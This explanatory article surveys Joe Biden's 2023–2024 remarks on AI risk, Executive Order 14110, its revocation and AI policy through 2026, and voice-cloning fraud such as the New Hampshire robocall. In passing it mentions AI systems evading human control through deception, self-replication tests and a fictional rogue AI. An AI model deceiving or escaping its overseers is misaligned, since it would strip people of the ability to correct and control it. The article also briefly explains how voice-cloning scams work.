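# Joe Biden's public remarks on the risks of AI, 2023–2024

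## What did Biden say about AI risk in the spring and summer of 2023?

Joe Biden, president of the United States from January 2021 to January 2025, spoke repeatedly in public about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) between April 2023 and September 2024. His audiences included science advisers, the heads of AI companies, newly commissioned officers, Congress and the United Nations General Assembly. Over the same period, his administration secured voluntary safety pledges from leading American AI companies and issued Executive Order 14110, which instructed federal agencies on the development and use of AI. Many of the remarks are very short, including several openings to closed meetings and a few asides to reporters. Biden's most alarmed remarks in the spring and summer of 2023 appear to have been unscripted.

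OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in 2022, had by then set off a race among large technology firms. In March 2023, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and other technology figures signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training advanced systems. At the end of May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined scientists and others in a one-sentence warning that AI posed a "risk of extinction" for humanity. *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’*, a Los Angeles Times report on one of Biden's June meetings, mentions both statements.

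### April and May

Biden had seen ChatGPT at work before he first spoke about it. In March, his science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, demonstrated it for him on a laptop in the Oval Office, according to *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024). In TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024), she recalled that they asked the chatbot about an obscure legal case Biden knew, had it explain the case as if to a first grader, and then had it write a legal brief and a song. She said Biden immediately turned to how people would use it, what other countries were doing and what the risks were.

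On April 4, Biden met the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts. The discussion was private, as Ambrose (2023) noted in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*, so the public record consists of a few minutes of opening remarks. In *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023), Biden told the panel that AI could help with disease and climate change, but that the country had to address potential risks "to our society, to our economy, to our national security". He mentioned privacy, bias and disinformation in particular. He added that technology companies had a responsibility "to make sure their products are safe before making them public". He repeated this position in much the same words at the AI meetings that followed.

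Biden ended his remarks by saying he would "hush up", as his mother used to put it. A reporter then asked him twice whether he thought AI was dangerous. He replied, "It remains to be seen. It could be." That is the transcript's wording; Miller (2023), in *Biden says tech companies must ensure AI products are safe*, a report for the Associated Press, leaves out the second "it". The next question was about the indictment of Donald Trump, and the exchange on AI went no further. Because this was an unprepared reply to a yes-or-no question, the remarks he had just finished are a better source for his considered view that day.

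A month later, on May 4, Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives at the White House: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. According to the White House readout, Biden "dropped by" to stress the importance of safety before release. The readout does not quote him directly. The remark usually associated with the visit, that the executives' work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", appears in *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs* (Boak, 2023), an AP story from the following month. The remark is blunter than anything he said in April, though Biden did not specify the danger. The official list of risks was broad, ranging from safety and security to civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values.

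### June: the Air Force Academy, Sunak and San Francisco

Biden first raised the risk of loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer direct or stop AI systems, in his *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy in Colorado Springs* (2023) on June 1. In a few sentences about AI, he told the graduating cadets that he had met eight leading AI scientists in his office, and that some of them were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning".

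Biden attributed the worry in that sentence to the scientists. He did not name them or say how many of the eight were worried, beyond "some". He also did not explain "overtake", which could mean that machines will plan better than people do or that people will lose the ability to stop them. Speaking for himself, he made the weaker claim that technologies such as AI and 3D printing "could change the character of conflict itself", and he said "we've got a lot to deal with", along with an incredible opportunity. He neither endorsed nor dismissed the scientists' fear. Moments earlier, in a list of global troubles, he had spoken of "the existential threat of climate change", but he did not use the word "existential" for AI, even though the extinction warning was only days old.

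Biden went further on June 8, late in a joint news conference with Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister (*The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, 2023). In his opening statement he had mentioned AI only alongside semiconductors and quantum computing, as technologies the two countries would develop "safely and responsibly". Laura Barrón-López of the PBS NewsHour then asked Biden about state laws on transgender people and asked Sunak about AI, including the extinction warning. Each man answered his own question, and Sunak said the warning was a reminder to work urgently. Biden didn't comment on the warning, but this proves little because nobody had asked him about it.

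Biden brought up AI while answering a BBC reporter who had asked why he would not sign a full trade agreement with Britain. He recalled meeting the technology's "very architects" and said they were "very concerned about it getting out of hand". He put their number at about thirteen, but the White House had listed only four company heads among the fourteen participants, so he may have been counting everyone at the meeting. He said AI might cure cancer but also had the potential to do "great damage if it's not controlled". He doubted that there had ever been such a fundamental technological change in human history, and called it "staggering". Some industry leaders, he said, were concerned about "whether a machine will be able to begin to think for itself". He acknowledged that this sounded like science fiction, and thought some of it came close.

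Biden was again partly relaying what others had said, but the words "great damage" and "staggering" were his own. They were the plainest acknowledgement of loss of control in his remarks that spring and summer, and he made it while digressing from a question about trade. He still ranked climate change as the greater threat, and later in the same news conference he called global warming the "single most consequential threat to humanity" if countries failed to deal with it.

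Biden returned to milder language on June 20, when he met eight experts from universities and advocacy groups at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco. Several were prominent critics of the industry, among them Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League. In *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he spoke of AI's "enormous promise and its risks", repeated his line about society, the economy and national security, and told his guests "I have a lot to learn". He did not mention machines that think for themselves. The press then left, but Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, afterwards told the Los Angeles Times that the president was engaged and that the conversation touched on AI and democracy. Steyer himself warned Biden that AI could worsen young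 people's mental health. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, described a request for public investment in AI. These concerns were about who owns the technology and whom it hurts now, and Biden's public remarks that day were consistent with them.

### July 21 and the voluntary commitments

A month after speaking in San Francisco, Biden gave a six-minute speech in the Roosevelt Room announcing that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. "These commitments are real, and they're concrete," he said, according to the White House transcript. He called them "a promising step" but said that managing the risk was "going to require some new laws, regulations, and oversight", and he promised to take executive action and work with both parties in Congress.

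The companies had made eight pledges, which the White House summarized in a fact sheet reproduced as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They would

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system;
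- help outsiders find and report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content;
- report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do;
- prioritize research on societal risks;
- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

Biden's account closely followed the fact sheet but stated some points more firmly. He described the companies as "rooting out bias and discrimination". According to the fact sheet, they would prioritize research on avoiding it and promised to release AI that reduces such dangers.

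A larger gap between Biden's remarks and the July text concerns timing. Biden said the companies would implement the commitments immediately. But as worded, the commitments applied to no product then on the market, because the text covered only generative models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, which it illustrated with systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.

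*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a fair test of whether the pledges were "real" and "concrete". It broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. Eight companies had joined Biden's original seven in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The average score was 53 percent. The original seven averaged 69 percent, with OpenAI at 83, Anthropic at 80 and Inflection at 37. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies, including Meta and Inflection, scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but the company scores average 17.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the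 point for sharing non-public information with the government.

Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what they had published about themselves, though only the pledge on public reporting had committed them to publish anything. A firm with excellent security that published nothing would score zero. The July group may also have scored well because its members were already doing what they pledged, so the scores don't show that the pledges changed anyone's behavior.

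Even so, "real" describes the commitments better than "concrete" does. The leading companies can point to public evidence for most of what they promised. But the commitments contained no criteria for deciding whether a company had kept them, so the researchers had to write their own. Two scorers working independently disagreed on nearly a quarter of the marks, in large part because the wording was ambiguous. It was unclear, for instance, what would count as "protecting children". The White House also didn't set up any mechanism to monitor compliance.

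Prabhakar was franker than Biden had been about the limits of voluntary commitments. In an AP interview that August, published in Fortune as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023), she said market realities were "by definition, a constraint" on how far individual companies could go, whatever their intentions. She said voluntary commitments were one part of the job, and the executive branch and Congress also had to do their parts.

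### The comparison with social media

Biden used almost the same words on April 4, June 20 and July 21 to compare AI to social media, which he said had shown the harm that powerful technology can do "without the right safeguards in place". In April he described harm to mental health, self-image and hope, "especially among young people". Each time he then asked Congress for privacy legislation that would limit the collection of personal data, ban advertising targeted at children and make companies put health and safety first.

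Biden believed that the government had been late to address social media and that the delay was harming American teenagers, according to *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an AP account published that October. His insistence that AI products be safe before release can be read as an effort to avoid the delay that occurred with social media in the 2010s.

The comparison with social media was useful because it gave a general audience a harm they had seen at home and tied AI to legislation Biden already wanted. It also shaped what he asked for. The privacy bill addressed data collection and advertising, and would have done little about a system that helps someone build a weapon, let alone one that escapes human direction. The harm from social media built up slowly and lawmakers could still act afterwards, but the scientists Biden quoted in Colorado were worried about AI harms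 that might not leave that option. When he signed the executive order in October, he linked the two subjects more directly, arguing that AI makes social media more addictive by using teenagers' data to work out what will keep them on their devices.

### Ten years against fifty

Biden also often predicted that the next ten years would bring more technological change than the last fifty. In San Francisco he introduced the prediction with "As I've said before". He had made it in his *Address to Joint Session of Congress* (2021) on April 28 of that year, well before ChatGPT, and had already tied it to the speed of artificial intelligence. In that speech he used it to argue for more research spending to keep up with China. By 2023 he was using it to introduce a warning. In July he called it "an astounding revelation to me", though he had made the same claim to Congress two years earlier.

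When Biden repeated his prediction that ten years would bring more change than the past fifty, he shortened the period. In his *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he said "maybe the next 5" and added "and that's a fact". Eleven months later, in his *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2024), he gave a range of two to ten years and said "I argue" instead of calling it a fact. Fitting more than fifty years of change into ten would require an average pace over five times that of the past half century, and a shorter period would require an even faster pace.

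| Date | Audience | Period in which change would exceed the last 50 years | Average pace this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 28, 2021 | Congress | 10 years | over 5 times |
| June 20, 2023 | AI experts, San Francisco | 10 years | over 5 times |
| July 21, 2023 | Seven AI companies | 10 years, "or even in the next few years" | over 5 times, or well above that |
| October 30, 2023 | Signing of the executive order | 10 years, "maybe the next 5" | over 5 to over 10 times |
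| September 24, 2024 | UN General Assembly | 2 to 10 years | over 5 to over 25 times |

Biden gave no evidence for any of these figures and no unit of measurement. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, tried to refute him in *Biden Prediction of More Technological Progress in the Next 10 Years* (2023), but its attempt mostly shows how hard the claim is to test. Its main evidence is a table of 51 innovations, one for each year from 1973 to 2023. A list with one item per year will look the same whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. The table also lists DVDs and DVD players separately and counts the discovery of the Higgs boson as a technology.

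ITIF had two better arguments than its table. The first is that people adopt inventions slowly. The first cellphone call took place in 1973, but it was 2016 before more American adults lived in homes with cellphones than in homes with landlines. This example also shows why Biden's forecast can't be scored without an agreed measure, since the cellphone belongs to the 1970s if we count inventions and to the 2010s if we count users. The second argument is that inventions tend to get harder as the easy ones run out. That assumes the inventors stay much the same, which a believer in Biden's forecast would deny, since AI might take over some of the inventing.

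### What aides said influenced him

Most of what the public knows about how Biden formed these views comes from people who worked for him. Boak and O'Brien reported several of their accounts on the morning of October 30, 2023, the day he signed the executive order, when his staff had reason to present him as engaged. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, recalled Biden telling him that they could not move "at a normal government pace". Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, described a president "as impressed and alarmed as anyone", who had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, read bad AI poetry and heard voice cloning that needed only three seconds of someone's speech. Biden also heard about hopeful uses of AI. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist talked to him about using it to explain the origins of the universe, and another scientist showed him how it could model extreme weather.

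These accounts fit Biden's public remarks. On June 8 he asked for watermarks on everything AI produces, which makes sense given that he had been looking at forgeries of himself. Boak and O'Brien draw the same connection.

In the best-known story, Biden spent part of a weekend at Camp David, the presidential retreat, watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI known as the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed, who watched it with him, told the AP that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Two days later Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, which is more than Reed had claimed. Reed's remark implies that Biden was concerned before he saw the film, and the dates support this. The film opened in American cinemas in July 2023, a month after Biden had stood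 beside Sunak and talked about machines that think for themselves.

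## What did Biden claim for his executive order, and did the order do it?

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in the East Room of the White House on October 30, 2023, after his longest speech on AI. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress and that a later president can revoke. In the speech, Biden promised that companies would have to prove their most powerful systems safe before use, and that Americans would be able to tell AI-generated content from real content. He also called the order the most significant step any government had ever taken on AI safety. All three claims went further than the text he signed, especially the first.

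### The speech

Biden began his case for the order with things AI already did well, such as helping forecasters predict the weather and commuters find the shortest route home. He said AI was also making life worse in some cases, and gave addictive social media as an example. He argued that the country had to govern AI to get its benefits and avoid its risks, and he saw "no other way around it". He described the order in five parts.

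| Head | Dangers Biden named | What he said the order would do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Chemical, biological and nuclear risks; hackers exploiting flaws in essential software; use of advanced AI chips against the United States | Make companies prove their most powerful systems safe; have the Energy Department deal with weapons risks; strengthen cyber defenses |
| Trust | Deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered recordings and images that appear to show a real person) used for smears, fake news and fraud; cloned voices | Help develop standards for watermarks and labels |
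| Rights | Loss of privacy; discrimination in housing, benefits and hiring | Support privacy technology; give guidance to landlords and federal contractors; prosecute civil rights violations |
| Consumers and workers | Harm from AI in health care; employers using AI to shortchange workers; lost jobs | Start a health safety program; report on AI and the labor market |
| American leadership | None in particular | Attract talent; work with allies and the United Nations |

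Biden ended by saying that the order was bold but that Congress still had to act. He repeated his earlier requests for limits on data collection and on advertising to children.

### Did companies have to prove their systems safe?

Biden said he was invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct or question private industry for national defense. He said he would use it to make companies "prove—prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used".

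Section 4.2 of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), covers "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. The last is a form of loss of control, a risk Biden had discussed beside Sunak in June but left out of this speech.

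Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the general threshold, so the duty mostly targeted the next generation of models.

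Companies developing such models, or planning to, had to tell the government about

- their training activities and plans, and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a system behave dangerously in order to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

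Anyone with a computing cluster whose theoretical maximum speed was at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and computing power. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

Section 4.2 did not let officials refuse or delay a release. It also did not require independent testing, although Biden told his audience that companies would share "rigorous independent test results". A company's own staff could do the red-teaming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had 270 days to write guidance on these tests. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for certain dangers, including biological weapons and self-replication, so a company that had run none would have had nothing to report. Once the guidance existed, companies had to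 report results from tests based on it, which arguably implies a duty to run them.

For example, a company might plan to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on a cluster that can perform at most 10^20 operations per second and averages 40 percent of that speed.

1. Before training, the company reports the planned run, its security measures and the cluster.
2. Training takes about 58 days.
3. The company's red team finds that the model gives a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen. Engineers train it to refuse. In a second round of tests it refuses most of the time, but not always.
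4. The company sends the government both sets of results and a description of the fix.
5. The next morning it releases the model.

The company has now met every duty in section 4.2. If it had needed approval, step 4 would have been an application, and the company would have had to wait while officials read the results. Officials could have asked for more tests or refused. Under the order, officials alarmed by the report could only try to persuade the company or look for another law to use against it.

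Biden's wording can reasonably be defended. His next sentence began "That means companies must tell the Government", so an attentive listener would have come away with roughly the right idea. Disclosure also discourages a company from releasing a model when officials already have evidence that it is dangerous. And a government that knows about a danger may find other powers to deal with it. In June 2026, without any licensing law, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

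But "before allowing them to be used" implies that somebody must approve their use, and the order gave nobody that job. Section 4.4 is also hard to reconcile with Biden's claim. It asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend, within 180 days, how to regulate models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction, including possible "requirements for safety evaluations". Biden would hardly have needed advice on whether to impose such requirements if he had just imposed them. His claim was wrong as worded. The order made companies disclose what they knew about the dangers of their systems, which was new and useful, but it let them decide whether to release those systems.

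Biden also overstated two other safety measures, though less severely. He said the Energy Department would "make sure" that AI systems posed no chemical, biological or nuclear risks, but the order only required it to build tools to evaluate those risks and guardrails to reduce them. He also promised "game-changing cyber protections", which in the order were pilot projects using AI to find and fix flaws in government software.

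The Commerce Department did use its power under the order to require reports from AI developers. In January 2024 the White House announced that developers had to report safety test results. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

### Was it the most significant action any government had taken?

Biden said that no government "anywhere in the world" had ever taken more significant action to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy. The examples of the European Union and China cast doubt on this claim for different reasons.

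The EU's AI Act was the more ambitious text. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, with outright bans on some uses of AI, requirements that high-risk systems had to meet before sale, and large fines. But Biden's claim was about action already taken, and when he spoke on October 30, 2023, the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the act. They reached a deal that December, and the act entered into force in August 2024.

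China already had binding rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. They required companies offering public services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, companies waited for clearance before launching chatbots to the public. This was close to what Biden described, although much of what officials checked was political, since the rules also required AI output to reflect "core socialist values".

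The best case for Biden's claim is the order's breadth. It filled 36 pages of the Federal Register and gave agencies work on subjects from DNA synthesis to visas for AI researchers. It also applied to the country where most of the leading developers were based. Someone who judges significance by the range of government activity started could fairly agree with him, but China's rules provided more power over unsafe products.

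### Would AI-generated content carry a label?

Biden accurately said that the Commerce Department would "help develop standards" for watermarking and labeling AI-generated content. He then told his audience that people would be able to tell what was real, but the order could not make that possible.

Section 4.5 required federal agencies to produce reports and guidance on labeling content, but it did not require private companies to label anything. Within 240 days, the Commerce Department had to report on existing methods for tracing where content came from, labeling it and detecting fakes. It then had 180 days to write guidance on the available tools. The White House budget office had another 180 days after that to tell federal agencies how to label the content they published. The officials who write federal purchasing rules had to "consider" taking the guidance into account.

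The full sequence allowed 600 days. If everyone had used all that time, the final step, on the government's own content, would have been due in June 2025, five months after the order was revoked. Biden didn't mention that even with a successful standard, a missing label wouldn't show that a recording is genuine, because a forger can use software that adds no watermark.

### How people reacted

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, welcomed the order as another step in the governance of AI, but NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, said the order would keep new competitors out of the market and expand federal power. The American Civil Liberties Union liked the order's attention to discrimination but objected that it put off addressing much of the use of AI by police and national security agencies. Section 4.8 did leave military and intelligence uses to a separate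 memorandum.

The Future of Life Institute, which was worried about catastrophic risks and had organized the March pause letter, said Congress needed to pass enforceable laws. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wanted to keep AI development open to small developers, and were pleased that the order did not require licensing. Both groups recognized that the order was weaker than the speech, but they disagreed about whether this was good.

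Republican critics objected to the order's effect on innovation and to Biden's use of a law associated with wartime production. In its 2024 platform, the party promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". The reporting duties make that charge difficult to support, because they fell on the few companies able to afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, counts only two main categories of regulation on AI and cloud companies in the order. The second would require cloud providers to report when foreign customers trained large models on their machines. In his message to Congress, *House Document 118-75* (White House), Biden described the cloud measures as "additional record-keeping and reporting requirements", much more modest language than he used in the East Room.

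The critics had a better argument about where the order might lead. Besides asking for advice on regulating dangerous models, Biden told officials to take steps toward making parts of the government's AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, so companies could reasonably have expected more rules.

### The revocation, and the law in December 2026

Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025) lists it as item 59 of 78 and also revokes the order behind Biden's PCAST. Some secondary accounts give January 23, probably because Trump signed a separate AI order that day (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). In a White House letter to the Speaker of the House dated March 17, 2025, Trump confirmed that the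 January 20 order had revoked Biden's.

Trump gave no reason specific to AI for revoking Biden's order. His January 20 order opens mainly with complaints about diversity programs, immigration and climate rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the wider change as a shift from governing AI risks to winning a race with China.

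By mid-2026 the Trump administration had become more worried about those risks. In April Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software flaws, which alarmed some federal officials, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). On June 2 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It also ruled out interpreting that provision as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

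In practice, the administration's approach was less voluntary than that wording suggests. After the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and launched it broadly only once the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress, a critic of Trump, calls this licensing in all but name, and the events it lists support that description. Within eighteen months of repealing Biden's order as a burden on innovation, Trump was exercising the power over releases that Biden had claimed in his speech but had not included in the order.

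No federal statute backed that power, and as of early December 2026 none required proof of safety before release. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed that month to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. But the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

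By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later proposals that would give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to what Biden said in 2023, because it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards.

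The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on November 19 under the title *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, including the company's own staff, and models would have to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency power to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

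## Why did Biden ask Congress to ban AI voice impersonation, and what came of it?

Biden described voice imitation more vividly than any other danger when he signed the order in October 2023. He said a fraudster could use a three-second recording of your voice to make an imitation good enough to fool your family and even you. He had watched a fake of himself and wondered, "When the hell did I say that?" After the audience laughed, he described criminals who use such voices to "scam loved ones into sending money". He thought the labels his order called for would let families recognize a real voice on the phone.

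### How the cloning and the scam work

Three seconds of audio can be enough to copy a voice because the software has already learned to produce speech from other recordings. Developers train a model on thousands of hours of speech by many people, and it learns how written words correspond to sounds and how voices differ. When a user supplies a new sample, the software converts it into numbers that capture features such as pitch, tone and accent. The user then types any text, and the software generates speech that fits both the text and those numbers. Microsoft researchers demonstrated this with three-second samples in January 2023, using a system called VALL-E. Longer samples usually give better copies because three seconds of speech contains little of a person's rhythm and emphasis.

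The scam is older than AI. A caller poses as a grandchild who has crashed a car or landed in jail, asks for money immediately and begs the grandparent to tell nobody. Before voice cloning, the caller had to account for an unfamiliar voice, perhaps by crying or claiming to have a cold. Now a scammer can clone the grandchild's voice from a social media clip, type out a plea and play it over the phone. An accomplice posing as a lawyer may then ask for gift cards, cryptocurrency or a wire transfer, because victims can rarely recover such payments. The grandparent can expose the scam by hanging up and calling the grandchild's usual number, but a frightened person may not think of it.

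### The New Hampshire robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received a robocall in what sounded like Biden's voice. It included one of his favorite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and urged them to save their vote for November, saying, "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." In fact, people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election.

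The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, describes how the call was made. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and paid a New Orleans street magician $150 to produce the recording with ElevenLabs software. Voice Broadcasting then placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of a sister company, Life Corp., and Lingo Telecom carried many of them onto the telephone network. Kramer had the calls display the number of a former state Democratic chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Biden had stayed off the ballot because of a dispute over the primary's date.

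Kramer had done some work for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals for the nomination, but said he had acted alone, according to an AP story in Fortune (2024). He said he wanted to warn people about AI. He also told investigators he had chosen the number's owner for that person's media contacts, which gives his explanation some support. But he aimed the calls at likely Democratic voters, and he gave his explanation a month later, after the magician had spoken to NBC News. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate, but the result does not show how many people stayed at home.

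On February 8 the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that restricts robocalls. Callers who use such voices therefore need the recipient's prior consent, unless the call is for an emergency or an exemption applies. The FCC announced that it had made AI voices in robocalls illegal, but the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' commentary *FCC Rules Voice-Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) points out that the ruling did not ban them.

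The fake Biden call probably hastened the ruling but did not start the process. The FCC had opened an inquiry the previous November, and a coalition of 26 attorneys general had asked for this reading of the law five days before the calls went out, according to *Attorney General Bonta Advocates for Consumer Protections Against AI-Generated Robocalls* (California Attorney General's Office, 2024). The law already covered "prerecorded" voices, and Kramer's message was a recording.

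Regulators, prosecutors and voters all took action over the calls, with mixed results.

| Target | Legal grounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lingo Telecom | FCC rules on verifying caller ID | FCC proposed a $2 million fine; Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024 |
| Kramer | Displaying a false number | FCC fined him $6 million in September 2024; he refused to pay |
| Kramer | 11 state charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate | Jury acquitted him of all 22 in June 2025 |
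| Kramer | Civil suit under federal voting and robocall laws and state election law | Judge awarded three voters $7,500 each in November 2025 and barred him from repeating the conduct; he refused to pay |

The fines had little to do with the cloned voice. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the FCC did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of breaking the robocall law it had just interpreted. The charge against Kramer was over the false number, so he would have faced it even if he had hired a human impressionist.

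At the criminal trial, Kramer's lawyers argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate, according to the Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). Kramer also called the primary a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it. The voters who sued him won by default on the robocall law, among other grounds. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer never appeared in court to contest their suit.

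The government may never collect the $6 million either. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to issue such fines, reasoning that nobody has to pay until the government wins a separate case before a jury, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains.

### Two sentences in the State of the Union

Biden raised the subject with Congress in his State of the Union address on March 7, 2024, about six weeks after the robocall. He gave AI two sentences near the end, in a list of requests he called his "unity agenda". They came after penalties for fentanyl trafficking and privacy protections for children online, and just before the care of veterans. The official White House transcript (2024) gives them as "Harness the promise of AI to protect us from peril" and "Ban AI voice impersonations and more."

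The first sentence is different in the prepared text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-94*, which reads "harness the promise of A.I. and protect us from its peril". That wording makes AI the source of the danger, while the spoken version has AI protecting the country from some other danger that Biden did not name. The New York Times' *Full Transcript of Biden’s State of the Union Speech* (2024) matches the official record of what he said. Some news reports, including VentureBeat's *Pres. Biden calls upon Congress to ban AI voice impersonation* (2024), quoted the prepared wording as though he had delivered it.

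The change was almost certainly a slip, since he next asked for a ban on something AI does. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford scientist who had met Biden in San Francisco, spoke to him after the address. She recalled in Connecticut Public's *Why one AI expert was pleased Biden addressed AI* (2024) that when she mentioned his remarks on AI, he replied, "yes, and we have to keep it safe".

Li also told Biden that he had made history by mentioning AI in a State of the Union speech for the first time. The Hill's opinion article *Robocalls are the least of our AI worries* (2024) also calls it a historic first. The claim appears to be right, but only because a new president's first address to a joint session of Congress does not, by custom, count as a State of the Union. Biden had spoken about AI in his first address, in April 2021.

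Biden did not explain why he chose voice impersonation from the risks he had discussed since 2023. Li said she didn't know either, but suggested that it symbolized disinformation in an election year. The robocall is the obvious reason for the timing, and Nextgov's *Biden calls for ban of AI voice impersonations* (2024) mentions it alongside the request. It can't be the whole explanation, because Biden was already alarmed by cloned voices in October. The subject also suited a list of bipartisan requests, since few politicians of either party want their voices impersonated.

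### What would a ban cover?

Biden did not define "voice impersonation". On a narrow reading, he wanted to ban the use of cloned voices to deceive people, as phone scammers do and as Kramer did. Such a law would still allow comedians to use cloned voices when the audience knows they are fake, studios to dub films, and patients to speak through copies of their own voices. It would also be the easiest to defend under the First Amendment. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, but the justices did not question laws against fraud.

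A narrow ban would add little protection against the family scam, which is a crime whatever voice the caller uses. It could do more in a case like Kramer's, where nobody lost money. If New Hampshire had defined impersonation by the sound of a voice, his lawyers could not have relied on the fact that the call didn't name Biden.

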